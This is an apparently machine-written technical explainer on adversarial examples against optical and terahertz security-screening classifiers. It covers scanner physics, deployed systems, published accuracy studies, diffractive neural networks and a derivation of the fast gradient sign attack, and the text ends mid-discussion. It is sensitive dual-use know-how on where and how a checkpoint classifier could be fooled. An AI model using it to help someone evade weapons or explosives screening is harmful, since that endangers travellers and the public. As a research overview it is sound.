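# Adversarial examples against optical and terahertz security screening

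## What do optical and terahertz screening systems measure, and where does a classifier decide?

Security screening at airports, borders and public buildings aims to find weapons, explosives and drugs that people carry under their clothes or inside packages. Much of the equipment uses electromagnetic waves that pass through cloth and paper, and a computer program often analyses the signal before an officer sees it. In newer systems, that program tends to be a classifier, which is software trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into categories such as "threat" and "no threat". Trained classifiers have a well-documented vulnerability to small, deliberate changes in the input, which can produce a wrong output even when a person would barely notice them. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

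Most work on adversarial examples concerns ordinary digital photographs. Since about 2021, a few research groups have extended it to optical neural networks, which do some or all of their computing by passing light through patterned components. Some of these groups name security screening as a possible use. Whether adversarial examples could matter at a checkpoint depends on what the sensors there measure and how many steps lie between a person walking in and the classifier's output.

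### The terahertz band

Terahertz radiation consists of electromagnetic waves with frequencies from about 0.1 to 10 terahertz (one terahertz is a trillion oscillations per second). The corresponding wavelengths run from 3 millimetres down to 0.03 millimetres, between those of microwaves and infrared light. The lower frequency limit is a convention. Bandyopadhyay, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Active Electronic Terahertz Imaging for Industrial Applications*, start the band at 0.3 terahertz, a wavelength of 1 millimetre, and treat 0.1 to 0.3 terahertz as a transition zone. The millimetre-wave body scanners common at airports use wavelengths of roughly 1 to 10 millimetres, so a scanner operating in the transition zone could be called either millimetre-wave or terahertz.

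Terahertz waves pass through dry, nonpolar materials, including most clothing, paper, cardboard and many plastics. Metal reflects them. Water absorbs them strongly, so they hardly enter the body, and the skin reflects part of the radiation. An object hidden under clothing can therefore show up against the skin. Moisture in the air also absorbs terahertz waves, which limits the working range.

Terahertz radiation is non-ionising, meaning that it cannot knock electrons out of molecules as X-rays do. A photon's energy is *hf*, where *h* is Planck's constant and *f* is the frequency. This is about 0.004 electronvolts at 1 terahertz and about 0.04 at 10 terahertz, the top of the band. Ionising a typical molecule takes around 10 electronvolts, more than two hundred times the energy of a 10 terahertz photon. The radiation can still cause heating, which depends on the power of the source.

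### Shape and spectrum

The proposal to screen people and parcels with terahertz waves is more than twenty years old, and later papers usually trace it to one review, *THz imaging and sensing for security applications* (Federici, Schulkin and colleagues, 2005). The review gave three reasons for the interest of the previous five years: many non-metallic materials are transparent to terahertz waves, explosives and illicit drugs have characteristic terahertz spectra, and the radiation poses no health risk to the people scanned. Li and Yu's *Late Breaking Results* (2021), an early attack on an optical neural network, cited the review for the claim that such networks were moving toward use in security screening and drug detection. The review supports using terahertz sensing at checkpoints, but not any particular kind of classifier, and it appeared thirteen years before the first diffractive neural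 network of the kind Li and Yu attacked.

Imaging by shape maps how strongly each point of a scene reflects, transmits or emits optical or terahertz waves. A person or a program then recognises an outline or notices something on the body that does not belong there. The wavelength limits how much detail the image can show. A wave of 1 millimetre is about two thousand times longer than a wave of green light, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues list the resulting diffraction, along with scarce sources and detectors, among the reasons terahertz images still have low contrast and are slow to acquire.

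Identification by spectrum asks what a thing consists of. The usual laboratory method is terahertz time-domain spectroscopy (THz-TDS), which records the electric field of a short terahertz pulse over time after the pulse has met a sample. A Fourier transform then splits the recorded pulse into its frequencies. Dividing the result by that of a reference pulse which met no sample gives

T(f) = E_sample(f) / E_reference(f),

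a number for each frequency that expresses how much the sample weakened and delayed the wave there. A substance that absorbs at particular frequencies leaves dips in T, and the pattern of dips serves as a fingerprint.

In practice, the measured signal combines the material's fingerprint with the effects of everything else the pulse encountered. *Detection and imaging of chemicals and hidden explosives using terahertz time-domain spectroscopy* (2025) attributes the inconsistent spectra that conventional methods give outside the laboratory to differences in sample geometry, thickness and packaging. The system it describes feeds the raw pulse from each pixel to a neural network, and it identified explosives under opaque paper with an average accuracy of 88.83%. Time-domain imaging also generally scans a scene point by point with moving parts, which makes it slow for screening a queue of passengers.

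### Where the waves come from

A passive sensor collects the radiation that warm bodies emit and that the surroundings reflect, without emitting any itself. A concealed object appears because it blocks some of the heat from the skin behind it. Colin Evans, then chief executive of the British manufacturer Thruvision, called this "the functional equivalent of looking at someone with night vision goggles" in the European Space Agency's *Terahertz security for e-commerce distribution centres & US border*. The agency co-patented the technology. The signal is weak, and the detector must be extremely sensitive when the temperature contrast is only a few degrees.

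An active sensor supplies its own illumination, so its signal is orders of magnitude stronger than a passive sensor's. Ordinary room-temperature electronics can detect that signal, and the designer controls the contrast. Security applications currently appear to favour active imagers, according to Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, probably because they resolve finer detail. Active systems can also measure a property of the wave that detectors measuring only power miss.

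### Amplitude and phase

That property is phase. For a child on a swing, amplitude is how far the swing travels from its resting point, and phase is where it is in its back-and-forth at a given moment. Two swings can have the same amplitude and opposite phases, with one going forward as the other comes back. A long-exposure photograph would show the width of each arc but not the timing. An ordinary camera loses the phase of light in a similar way. Visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second, far too fast for the sensor to follow, so each pixel records only the average power, or intensity.

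Physicists write both quantities as one complex number per point, U = A·exp(iφ), with A the amplitude and φ the phase; a map of such numbers is a complex field. The intensity is |U|² = A², from which φ has dropped out. Phase matters all the same, because waves that meet add up before any detector squares them. For two waves the intensity is

I = A₁² + A₂² + 2A₁A₂·cos(φ₁ − φ₂).

Two equal waves produce four times the intensity of one when they are in step, but cancel when they are exactly out of step. A phase change that a camera cannot record at one place can therefore change the pattern of bright and dark further along the beam. Optical neural networks use this effect to compute, so an attacker can target them by altering phase, which a photograph does not record.

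Terahertz devices differ in whether they record phase as well as amplitude. Time-domain spectroscopy records both because it measures the wave's electric field. Coherent receivers also record both, by comparing the incoming wave with a reference wave. Almost all commercial terahertz cameras record only power.

### One scan from illumination to search

An active body scanner at a checkpoint uses antennas to send out waves of known frequency and strength. The operator controls this step, so a drifting transmitter, poor calibration or stray radiation from other equipment can change the result. A passive system relies on heat radiated by the body and the room instead of transmitted waves, so its measurements depend on the conditions that day.

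The waves then cross the clothing and scatter off the skin and whatever lies on it. The person being screened has the most influence at this stage, because what they wear or carry and how they stand and move all affect the returning wave. Nearly all of this variation is innocent, but buttons and folds in clothing are known to cause false alarms.

The returning wave passes through the air and the scanner's housing before it reaches the receivers, which digitize it. Anything in that path alters the field, and the receivers add noise.

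A scanner that records phase then reconstructs an image by combining the signals from many antenna positions. For each point in space, the computer undoes the delay that a wave from that point would have picked up on its way to each antenna, then adds the results. The contributions reinforce one another where something reflected the wave and mostly cancel elsewhere. No new physical influence enters at this step, but each measurement contributes to many pixels, so an earlier local disturbance of the wave can affect a wider area of the image. The calculation also assumes that the person kept still.

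The finished image goes to automatic threat recognition software, where a classifier decides what to mark as a suspected threat without a human reading the image first. Since 2013, officers in the United States have seen only a generic body outline with boxes over the places the software marked, because Congress prohibited the display of detailed images. Software therefore largely determines the balance between alarms and clearances, and an operator can change that balance without changing the hardware. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did so in 2023, when it updated the algorithm on nearly 1,000 units. False alarms and pat-downs fell, according to the agency's account in Passenger Terminal Today.

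The final step is a human check, which happens only when the software raises an alarm. An officer searches the place the software marked and can correct a false alarm, though the search takes time and is undignified for the passenger. If the software marks nothing, the screen turns green and the passenger walks on. Only another layer of security, such as a random search, can then catch a missed item.

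### What is in service

The body scanners common at airports work at millimetre wavelengths. TSA began deploying them in 2008, according to the Federal Register's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), which describes the technology then in use as millimetre-wave imaging. An undated TSA page lists nearly 950 units at about 340 US airports. Small airports have them too, including one in West Virginia described in TSA's *Advanced Imaging Technology unit installed at Raleigh County Memorial Airport* (2025). A US government laboratory certifies such scanners, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Independent Test and Evaluation of Millimeter Wave Advanced Imaging Technology* (2026).

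The German manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz (2026) reported in January 2026 that more than 2,000 of its QPS201 millimetre-wave scanners were in airports worldwide, over 100 of them in the United States, and announced a further TSA order for host cities of the football World Cup. Adams (2025) reports in *Frankfurt Becomes the World's First Airport to Use Walk-Through Security Scanners* that a model from the same company, which passengers walk through without stopping, went into regular use at Frankfurt in February 2025 after a year's trial. The American HEXWAVE, also a walk-through scanner, combines millimetre waves, three-dimensional imaging and artificial intelligence, according to AviationPros' *Liberty Defense Expands Aviation Footprint With HEXWAVE Deployment at Major U.S. Airport*. MIT's *Walk-through screening system enhances security at airports nationwide* dates the first TSA tests to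 2023 and the first airport deployments, for screening employees, to 2024.

Smith (October 2026) reported in *Leidos Wins $672M TSA Checkpoint Screening Contract* that the contractor Leidos would install, move and remove imaging, X-ray and trace-detection systems at US checkpoints over eight years.

Terahertz systems are less widespread, and those in routine use are mainly passive imagers. ESA's *US Customs and Border Protection monitoring ports of entry* (2020) counted more than 200 users of Thruvision's technology, including the US border agency. By August 2026, Thruvision reported deployments in more than 30 countries and described its detection software as AI-based in *Canadian Government Contract Award*, which concerns the entrance to a municipal building. The company's recent airport orders are for screening workers. Alliance News (2026) reported a $600,000 order in March for five systems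 at Orlando, which brought the number of US airports using the company's products to five. Holloway's *Thruvision Asian Airport Contract Drives 113% AIM Share Price Surge* (2026) reported a September order of more than £3 million for regional airports in Asia, the company's largest from the region.

These systems look for objects on the body. None of these deployments uses terahertz spectra to identify explosives, the application that made the 2005 review famous. Laboratory results about a spectral classifier therefore concern a different machine from the imager at a staff entrance.

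### Adversarial examples, and where a change can enter

An adversarial example is an input changed on purpose, often slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In symbols, let f be the classifier, x an input that it labels correctly, and δ the change. The attacker looks for a δ such that f(x + δ) is wrong while

|δⱼ| ≤ ε for every element j of the input.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attack may make to any one element. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 lets each pixel change by at most a tenth of the full range. In a complex field, amplitude and phase have different units, so anyone setting a budget must specify which of them it limits. Li and Yu therefore study changes to amplitude, to phase and to both as separate attacks.

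How much the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, along with the physics of any sensor involved, and can calculate which change does the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or works on a substitute model and hopes that its errors carry over to the target. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks, because stopping attacks that ignore the defence is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who has studied it.

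The word "attack" also covers interventions at quite different stages of screening, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. If s is the physical scene, P is the travel of the waves from the scene to the sensor, D is detection, R is reconstruction and f is the classifier, the system's answer is f(R(D(P(s)))).

Editing a digital image changes the numbers after R. For example, Jiao, Song and Xiang (2022) altered images that were then fed into an optical neural network, and the network misclassified most of them although they looked very similar to the originals. At a checkpoint, this kind of attack requires access to the scanner's computer, and an intruder with that access could probably change the verdict itself more easily.

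Altering what the sensor receives means changing the wave between P and D. *ADVFilter* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) did this to an ordinary camera by placing a specially designed filter in its optical path. *Physics-aware Complex-valued Adversarial Machine Learning in Reconfigurable Diffractive All-optical Neural Network* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) did it on laboratory hardware in visible light, using liquid-crystal panels to set the light that the optical classifier received. In both cases the experimenters controlled the apparatus, which a traveller does not.

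Altering the object means changing s and leaving the later stages alone. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Physical World*, focuses a research programme on such physical attacks, on the ground that the weakness also affects deployed systems. A fabricated adversarial object is one manufactured for this purpose, as opposed to a displayed or simulated pattern. Its maker faces constraints that someone editing an image does not. The object has to work despite manufacturing errors, movement and a position that its maker does not fully control, and it affects the classifier only through P, D and R, which turn one change in the scene into linked changes across many pixels. A budget of ε per pixel, the natural measure for an edited image, has no direct counterpart for an object, and a small ε in a simulation does not establish that anyone could build an object with the same effect.

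## How well do terahertz classifiers recognise explosives, weapons and drugs?

The risk from an adversarial object depends partly on how well a terahertz classifier works when nobody is trying to fool it. A smuggler has little reason to design such an object if the classifier already misses many prohibited items. Published scores range from about 70% to nearly 100%, but they measure different tasks, and the highest come from narrow tests.

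### Naming a substance from its reflected pulses

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran the explosives test reported in *Detection and imaging of chemicals and hidden explosives using terahertz time-domain spectroscopy*, a preprint in December 2025 and a journal article in January 2026. Their laser emits flashes lasting 135 femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond). Part of each flash drives a terahertz source, and the resulting pulse reflects off a spot 2 millimetres wide on the sample to a detector. The rest of the flash goes to the detector, which responds only at the instant this light arrives. To measure the whole returning wave, the apparatus lengthens one light path in 10,100 small steps, each capturing a different moment of the wave, which takes about 3 seconds. A motor then moves the sample by a millimetre and the measurement starts again.

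One spot returns several pulses. The first reflects off the sample's top surface, and another reflects off the metal holder if the beam also hits it. A third pulse crosses the sample, reflects off its lower face and crosses it again, so it carries most of the information about what the material absorbs. Later pulses make extra round trips inside the sample.

These echoes explain why a plain Fourier transform of the whole record tends to fail. Suppose that a second copy of a pulse arrives a time τ after the first, weaker by a factor r. The power spectrum of the two together is

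|E(f)|² · [1 + r² + 2r·cos(2πfτ)],

where E(f) is the spectrum of the first pulse alone. The cosine lays ripples across the spectrum, spaced 1/τ apart. In a tablet 3 millimetres thick with a refractive index of 1.5, the echo from the lower face lags by 30 picoseconds (thousandths of a nanosecond), which puts a ripple every 33 gigahertz. A thicker tablet of the same substance has its ripples elsewhere, and they can mask or imitate the dips that identify the material.

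The UCLA group therefore cut each record into 13-picosecond segments, each containing one pulse, and discarded the pulses' arrival times. The short segments reduced the spectral resolution to about 77 gigahertz, which the researchers judged sufficient for their substances.

Two neural networks then process the segments. ClassNet takes one pulse at a time and outputs a probability for each substance and for the bare metal holder. The class with the highest probability across a pixel's pulses becomes that pixel's label. EdgeNet takes all of a pixel's pulses together and predicts whether the pixel lies on a sample's boundary, where scattering weakens and distorts the signal. If EdgeNet predicts an edge and ClassNet's highest probability is below 0.95, the pixel is labelled as edge. Otherwise it keeps ClassNet's label. Finally, each pixel takes the majority label of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and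 a clean-up step removes isolated specks.

The group trained the networks on eight substances: four pharmaceutical compounds and four that the paper classes as explosives. On new, uncovered samples, pixel accuracy averaged 99.42% and was at least 98% for every substance. The 88.83% average for explosives under opaque paper covers a range from about 76% to almost 99% for individual substances.

The covered average includes the background as a fifth category. If all five categories carry equal weight, the networks labelled about 87% of background pixels correctly. At a checkpoint, mislabelling a background pixel as an explosive could start a false alarm.

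Pixel accuracy also does not measure the chance of catching an item. Neighbouring pixels come from the same sample, and each pixel's label depends on a vote among those around it, so their errors tend to occur together. A system could mislabel a quarter of an explosive's pixels and still flag the object, or mislabel few pixels overall and miss one object completely.

The samples were discs 10 millimetres across, on a laboratory stage at the focus of a mirror. The system was not tested on people, through clothing, among other items in a real bag or on anything that moved by itself, and nobody tried to deceive it. The researchers list more chemicals, more kinds of packaging and mixtures of substances within one pixel as future work.

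Slow scanning is another obstacle. Scanning an area of 12 by 12 millimetres took about 447 seconds, or 3.1 seconds per square millimetre, while the networks' processing took about a second. At the same rate, an envelope of 220 by 110 millimetres would take around 21 hours. The researchers propose replacing the single detector with an array that records many points at once. They suggest uses such as examining swabs and suspicious powders in the mail, where scanning a small area may be enough.

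Terahertz cameras that measure only power are faster, but they cannot supply the pulses that ClassNet uses. In *Real-time Terahertz Compressive Optical-Digital Neural Network Imaging*, Wu, Latifi and colleagues (2025) pass the wave through printed layers that compress the signal before it reaches a sensor array. A digital network then reconstructs the image at two frames a second. The system produces images of objects but does not identify threats or substances.

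### Ordinary covering as a shift in the data

Covering the samples with a sheet of paper lowered the UCLA system's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, partly because the training set contained only uncovered samples. The sheet adds a reflection and slightly alters the wave that passes through it, so the networks received signals unlike those they had learned from. Machine-learning researchers call this a data shift, meaning that the inputs in use follow a different distribution from the inputs in training.

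The researchers held back the covered samples on purpose, to see how the networks would cope with unfamiliar conditions. They did not search for a covering that would produce the most errors, and an attack consists of that search. Let C be the set of possible coverings, c(x) the signal from sample x under covering c, y the correct label, and ℓ the error, equal to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The error rate under ordinary conditions is an average over the coverings that people happen to use:

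E_x E_c [ ℓ(f(c(x)), y) ].

Someone who knows the classifier and chooses the covering produces instead

E_x [ max over c in C of ℓ(f(c(x)), y) ].

Average accuracy under everyday coverings is an upper limit on accuracy against an opponent who can choose among them, because the opponent can pick the covering that causes the most errors. The average does not show how much lower accuracy could fall. The UCLA test gives even less information about that drop because it used only one kind of cover, which makes the average and the worst case the same.

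Data shifts and adversarial attacks also have related causes. A trained network relies on whatever regularities separated the classes in its training data, including some that don't hold elsewhere. Ordinary variation breaks some of these by accident, while an attacker looks for the ones that break most easily. If a classifier performs poorly when plain paper covers the item, it depends on such regularities, but performing well through paper would not rule this out.

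A shift does more harm when it disturbs the features that the network uses. The same UCLA networks, trained only on intact samples, correctly identified cracked and irregular pharmaceutical tablets. Cracks change the timing and relative strength of the echoes, but the pulse that has crossed the material keeps its characteristic shape, which ClassNet uses to identify the material. Absorption peaks are less stable. In a 2015 study cited in the UCLA paper, Puc and colleagues covered their samples with paper and textiles and found that secondary reflections significantly altered the observed peaks.

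Differences between scanners can also cause a shift, for instance when one produces noisier images than another. Researchers working on body images raise the same concern about data from different inspection stations.

### Finding objects on the body

Body imagers rely on shape, so researchers usually score their software as an object detector, which draws a box around each suspected item and names it. A box typically counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the types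 of object.

Cheng, Ji and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported an early high score in *Improved SSD network for fast concealed object detection and recognition* (2022). They collected 896 images of volunteers with a passive 0.2-terahertz camera. The volunteers carried up to two objects under their clothes, a metal model pistol and a model mobile phone. The team started from SSD, a standard detector that finds and labels objects in one pass. They gave it a deeper network for extracting features, combined coarse and fine features so that it would not miss small objects, and added a mechanism that gives more weight to the relevant parts of the image.

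They also changed the training loss to the focal loss,

FL(p) = −α(1 − p)^γ · log p,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, the team's setting, the factor (1 − p)² is 0.01 for an example that the network already gets right with 90% confidence and 0.25 for one at 50%. Training then concentrates on the hard cases, which matters when most of every image is empty background.

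With all the changes, the mAP rose from 95.04% to 99.92%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 0.98. The Aerospace Information Research Institute's *Deep Learning Technology Enables Terahertz Security Inspection More Accurate and Faster* (2022) concluded that the method can meet the real-time needs of security inspection. The software's speed supports this conclusion, since it processed 17 images a second and the passive imagers of the time produced at most about 10.

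The accuracy figure is much weaker evidence. The detector had to distinguish only two objects, and the team did not report the size of the test set. They also doubled the data to 1,792 images by mirroring each one before running the experiments. If they split the data into training and test sets after that step, some test images would have had mirrored copies in the training set, and the score would overstate the detector's accuracy.

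The classifier looks less impressive on another of the team's own measures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detections against false alarms. The area was 0.87, meaning that the classifier wrongly ranked a randomly chosen negative case above a randomly chosen positive one about 13% of the time. The paper calls this good discrimination and does not explain how it fits with an mAP of almost 100%.

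*Enhancing concealed object detection in active THz security images with adaptation-YOLO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same institute, used active terahertz images and a wider range of objects, and its detector scored much lower. The researchers split a public set of 3,157 images of ten volunteers into 2,526 for training and 631 for testing. Their modified version of YOLOv8, a widely used detector, reached an mAP of 71.2%, against 66.7% for the unmodified version.

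Even this figure somewhat overstates how well the detector finds concealed objects, because one of the eleven classes in the average is the human body, which appears in every image and which the detector found with an AP of 99.9%. Without that class, the mean for the ten kinds of concealed object is 68.3%. Cigarette lighters, the hardest class, scored 35.6%. The paper presents it as progress that the log-average miss rate, a summary of missed objects over a range of false-alarm levels, fell below 50% for six types of object.

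The drop from 99.92% to 71.2% suggests that the near-perfect score was due in large part to an easy task. The later data set has five times as many types of concealed object, several of them small and similar to one another. The drop therefore does not show that active imaging is worse than passive imaging or that detectors have deteriorated.

The data set is also small, with ten volunteers and 3,157 images. The rarest type of object appears 64 times, so a test set holding a fifth of the images would contain about a dozen examples of it, and one or two lucky detections could noticeably change its score. Each volunteer appears in about 316 images. Unless the researchers split the data by volunteer, the detector was tested on people who also appeared in its training images. The researchers expect the data to vary between inspection stations, and they name adaptation to new data as future work.

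Precision also depends heavily on the proportion of images that contain a concealed object. *DEF-YOLO* (Bhardwaj, 2025) counts concealed objects in 1,194 of the 3,157 images, or 38%, which is far more than among real passengers. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95% of people carrying a threat and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 38% of people carry one, about 92% of its alarms are correct. If one person in 10,000 does, roughly one alarm in 530 is correct. Any score built on precision, including mAP, therefore depends on the test set's mix of people as well as on the detector. For a checkpoint, the more useful figures are the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate and the number of people each rate was measured on.

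### Letting the optics do part of the detecting

In all of these systems, a digital network processes measurements after the sensor has recorded them. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Sensing of Hidden Objects and Defects*, another UCLA project, did most of the processing before the terahertz wave reached the sensor. Their processor has four layers, two before the sample and two after it, whose surface relief shapes the wave by diffraction. The team optimised the 10,000 features of each layer in a computer simulation, then 3D-printed the layers.

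A single detector measures the power of the emerging wave at two wavelengths, about 0.8 and 1.1 millimetres. From these powers, s₁ and s₂, the system computes the score

s = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

and reports a hidden structure if s is at least 0.5. In other words, it compares two numbers. It forms no image, so it avoids the slow point-by-point scan, but an operator also has no picture to look at when the answer seems doubtful.

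The task was to find small cavities between two silicon wafers, although the title refers to "hidden objects" and the paper mentions security screening. The team trained the processor on 20,000 simulated wafers with cavities and 20,000 copies of one flawless wafer. In simulation, it detected 89.62% of 2,000 new defective samples. It detected all the largest cavities tested, which were 3 millimetres wide and 0.3 millimetres deep, but only 57% of those 0.75 millimetres wide, which are smaller than either wavelength.

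The simulated false-positive rate was zero, but the test contained only one flawless sample, which scored 0.4988, just below the threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.4989 would have raised detection to 90.48%, but the researchers kept 0.5 because, at the lower threshold, a slight experimental error could have caused a false alarm on the flawless wafer.

In laboratory tests, the printed device correctly classified ten real wafers, nine with a cavity and one without, using the average of five measurements for each. The team then measured another flawless wafer ten times and averaged every possible group of five measurements. About 10.7% of the 252 groups gave a false positive. Because all the groups came from the same ten measurements of one wafer, this figure shows how much measurement noise can affect the result, but it is a poor estimate of the false-alarm rate across different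 wafers.

The experiment shows that printed optics can do a useful part of a terahertz detection task, but it gives no accuracy figure for weapons, explosives or drugs. A clothed person also varies far more than a pair of flat wafers in a fixed holder, and even for the wafers, the paper lists misalignment between the layers and the sample as a possible problem.

### Drugs, legal and illicit

Tests on pharmaceutical and illicit samples support different claims about drug recognition. The UCLA explosives study tested four pharmaceutical compounds, including three often used as tablet fillers (microcrystalline cellulose, dibasic calcium phosphate and mannitol) and the painkiller ibuprofen. ClassNet distinguished them with accuracies between 98.26% and 100% when they were pressed into tablets and left uncovered. The study tested only the explosives under paper, so it gives no accuracy figures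 for covered drugs.

The study included no illicit drug, so it did not test its suggestion that the system could examine illicit substances on swabs. Research on illicit drugs goes back at least to 2003, when Kawase and colleagues published a paper on imaging them by their spectral fingerprints. The 2015 work by Puc and colleagues used simulants, which imitate the relevant properties of a controlled substance. Such work helps establish whether a drug has a recognisable terahertz signature. Testing whether a trained classifier can pick out that signature under everyday packaging requires including the drug among the trained classes.

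ClassNet's design makes that requirement strict, because its probabilities always add up to 1 over the eight substances and the metal holder, with no category for "something else". A drug absent from training would therefore come out as one of those nine classes, or as an edge, and nothing in the method guarantees low confidence. Street drugs also tend to be mixtures, which the UCLA researchers leave to future work.

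## How does an optical neural network classify, and how is an adversarial input computed for it?

A diffractive neural network is a stack of patterned layers that classifies an input by diffracting the light that passes through it. Diffraction is the spreading of a wave after it meets an edge or a small opening. In the UCLA wafer test, printed layers of this kind reduced a terahertz wave to two power readings, and comparing the two gave the result. UCLA researchers had earlier used such layers to sort inputs into ten classes. Computing an adversarial input for a diffractive network involves much the same calculations as training it.

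### The first printed classifier

Lin, Rivenson and colleagues (2018), in *All-optical machine learning using diffractive deep neural networks*, introduced the design with a terahertz device that recognised handwritten digits. They trained it by computer on 55,000 small images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then 3D-printed the five resulting layers and placed them in a 0.4-terahertz beam. Each layer was 8 centimetres square, stood 3 centimetres from the next and held 200 × 200 cells.

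A cell works by delaying the wave. Light travels more slowly in plastic than in air, so a cell of thickness h adds a phase of

θ = 2π(n − n_air)h / λ,

where n is the refractive index of the plastic, n_air that of air and λ the wavelength. Luo, Mengu and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Task-Specific Optical Systems Using Broadband Diffractive Neural Networks*, give the formula in this form. At Lin's wavelength of 0.75 millimetres and an index of 1.72, about half a millimetre of extra plastic delays the wave by half a cycle, the largest delay the digit classifier used.

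The output plane had ten marked regions, one per digit, and the network's answer was the digit whose region received the most power. In simulation, the network classified 91.75% of 10,000 new digits correctly. For the laboratory test, the team printed 50 digits as physical objects, and the device classified 44 of them (88%) correctly. The team had chosen all 50 from digits that the simulation classified correctly, so the 88% measures how often the device agreed with the simulation. The device's accuracy on digits in general would be about 81% if it failed on every digit the simulation got wrong.

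A second printed network classified pictures of clothing, which the team encoded in the phase of the beam instead of its amplitude. The device's output matched the simulation's on 45 of 50 objects. The network could classify such objects even though an image that recorded only power would have been nearly blank.

The light crosses the stack in less than a nanosecond, but reading the result took much longer in this experiment because a single detector on a motorised stage had to scan the output plane point by point.

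### From input field to class

The calculation starts with a complex field at the input plane, U₀(k) = A(k)·exp(iφ(k)), where k labels a point, A is the amplitude there and φ the phase. The wave then travels to the first layer. Every point of the input plane acts as the source of a small new wave, and the field that arrives at a point p is the sum of them all:

V₁(p) = Σ_k w(p, k)·U₀(k).

The factor w describes how a wave changes on its way from k to p:

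w(p, k) = (d / r²)·(1/(2πr) + 1/(iλ))·exp(2πir/λ),

where d is the spacing between the planes and r the straight-line distance from k to p. (A constant for the area of a cell is left out.) The exponential turns the phase by one full cycle for every wavelength travelled, and the other factors weaken the wave with distance and angle.

At the layer, each cell multiplies the arriving field by its own complex number:

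U₁(p) = t₁(p)·V₁(p), with t₁(p) = a₁(p)·exp(iθ₁(p)).

Here θ₁ is the delay set by the cell's thickness and a₁ is the fraction of the amplitude that gets through. In an ideal phase mask a₁ is 1 everywhere, and the delays are the only numbers to train. The same two operations, travel and multiplication, repeat for each of the L layers. After the last one the field travels to the detector, which records the intensity at each point q:

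I(q) = |V_{L+1}(q)|².

The score for class c, S_c, is the total intensity over the region D_c assigned to that class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

For layers of 200 × 200 cells, each travelling step involves 1.6 billion products. Since w depends only on the offset between k and p, the sum is a convolution, which a computer can calculate much faster with Fourier transforms. A poorly chosen formula for w can make the simulation wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained their visible-light network with a common approximation, the simulation predicted a clear bright spot, but the apparatus produced a random-looking pattern. Evaluating the diffraction integral more carefully removed the mismatch. An attack computed with a poor model of the optics could likewise fail on the real device.

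### One matrix and one squaring

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Comment on "All-optical machine learning using diffractive deep neural networks"*, objected to calling Lin's device a deep neural network. Travel through air and multiplication by a mask are linear operations, so any number of layers amounts to a single matrix M, and the field at the detector is M·U₀. An ordinary deep network has a nonlinear function between its layers, which keeps them from collapsing into one in the same way. In Lin's device the only nonlinear step is the squaring at the detector.

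Lin's team replied in *Response to Comment on "All-optical machine learning using diffractive deep neural networks"* (2018) that their results and conclusions stood, and that designers could add nonlinear materials. The comment's mathematical point is still correct. But extra layers help in practice, because a single mask of 40,000 cells has far too few adjustable values to produce most matrices with 1.6 billion entries. Adding two layers to the original five raised the simulated accuracy to 93.39%.

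Linearity makes the effect of an altered input unusually easy to write down. Let E_c be the operation that keeps the field inside region D_c and sets it to zero elsewhere, and let † denote the conjugate transpose. Then

S_c = U₀†H_cU₀, where H_c = M†E_cM,

and for any change δ to the input field,

S_c(U₀ + δ) = S_c(U₀) + 2·Re(δ†H_cU₀) + δ†H_cδ.

This is exact. The middle term grows in proportion to the change, and the last term grows with its square.

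Wei and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the detector readings can move. If ‖U‖ is the square root of the total power in a field, then the changes in intensity, added up over the whole detector without regard to sign, come to at most

‖δ‖·(‖U₀‖ + ‖U₀ + δ‖).

They used the limit to argue that such a classifier struggles to tell similar images apart. The limit also provides a modest guarantee against attack. If the winning score leads every other score by more than this amount, no change of size ‖δ‖ can alter the answer. If the lead is 20% of the input power, a generous assumption for a device that absorbs and scatters much of its light, the guarantee covers every change with ‖δ‖ below about 9.5% of ‖U₀‖.

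A per-point budget easily exceeds that. Changing each of 40,000 points by ε gives ‖δ‖ = 200ε. If a fifth of the points are fully bright and the rest are dark, ‖U₀‖ is about 89, so with a budget of ε = 0.1, ‖δ‖ can reach 22% of ‖U₀‖. The guarantee no longer applies at that size, but this doesn't show that an attacker can find a change that works.

### The gradient-sign step for a real input

Training adjusts the masks to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. An attack keeps the masks fixed and adjusts the input to raise the same loss. Both need derivatives of the loss, which backpropagation computes by applying the chain rule from the output back towards the input.

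The simplest attack of this kind comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a real-valued input x with n elements and correct label y, let J(x, y) be the loss, and let gⱼ be the derivative of J with respect to xⱼ. For a small change δ,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ.

The attacker wants the sum as large as possible while keeping |δⱼ| ≤ ε. Each term involves only one δⱼ, so the terms can be maximised separately. The best choice is +ε where gⱼ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

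δ = ε·sign(g).

The loss then rises by about ε·Σⱼ|gⱼ|. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it needs only one calculation of the gradient.

If the gⱼ have an average size of m, the rise is εmn. It grows with the number of elements even though no element moves by more than ε, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a wrong answer. If each element instead moves by +ε or −ε at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically around εm√n when the gⱼ are similar in size. For an input of 40,000 points, the computed change is about 200 times as effective as random noise of the same size.

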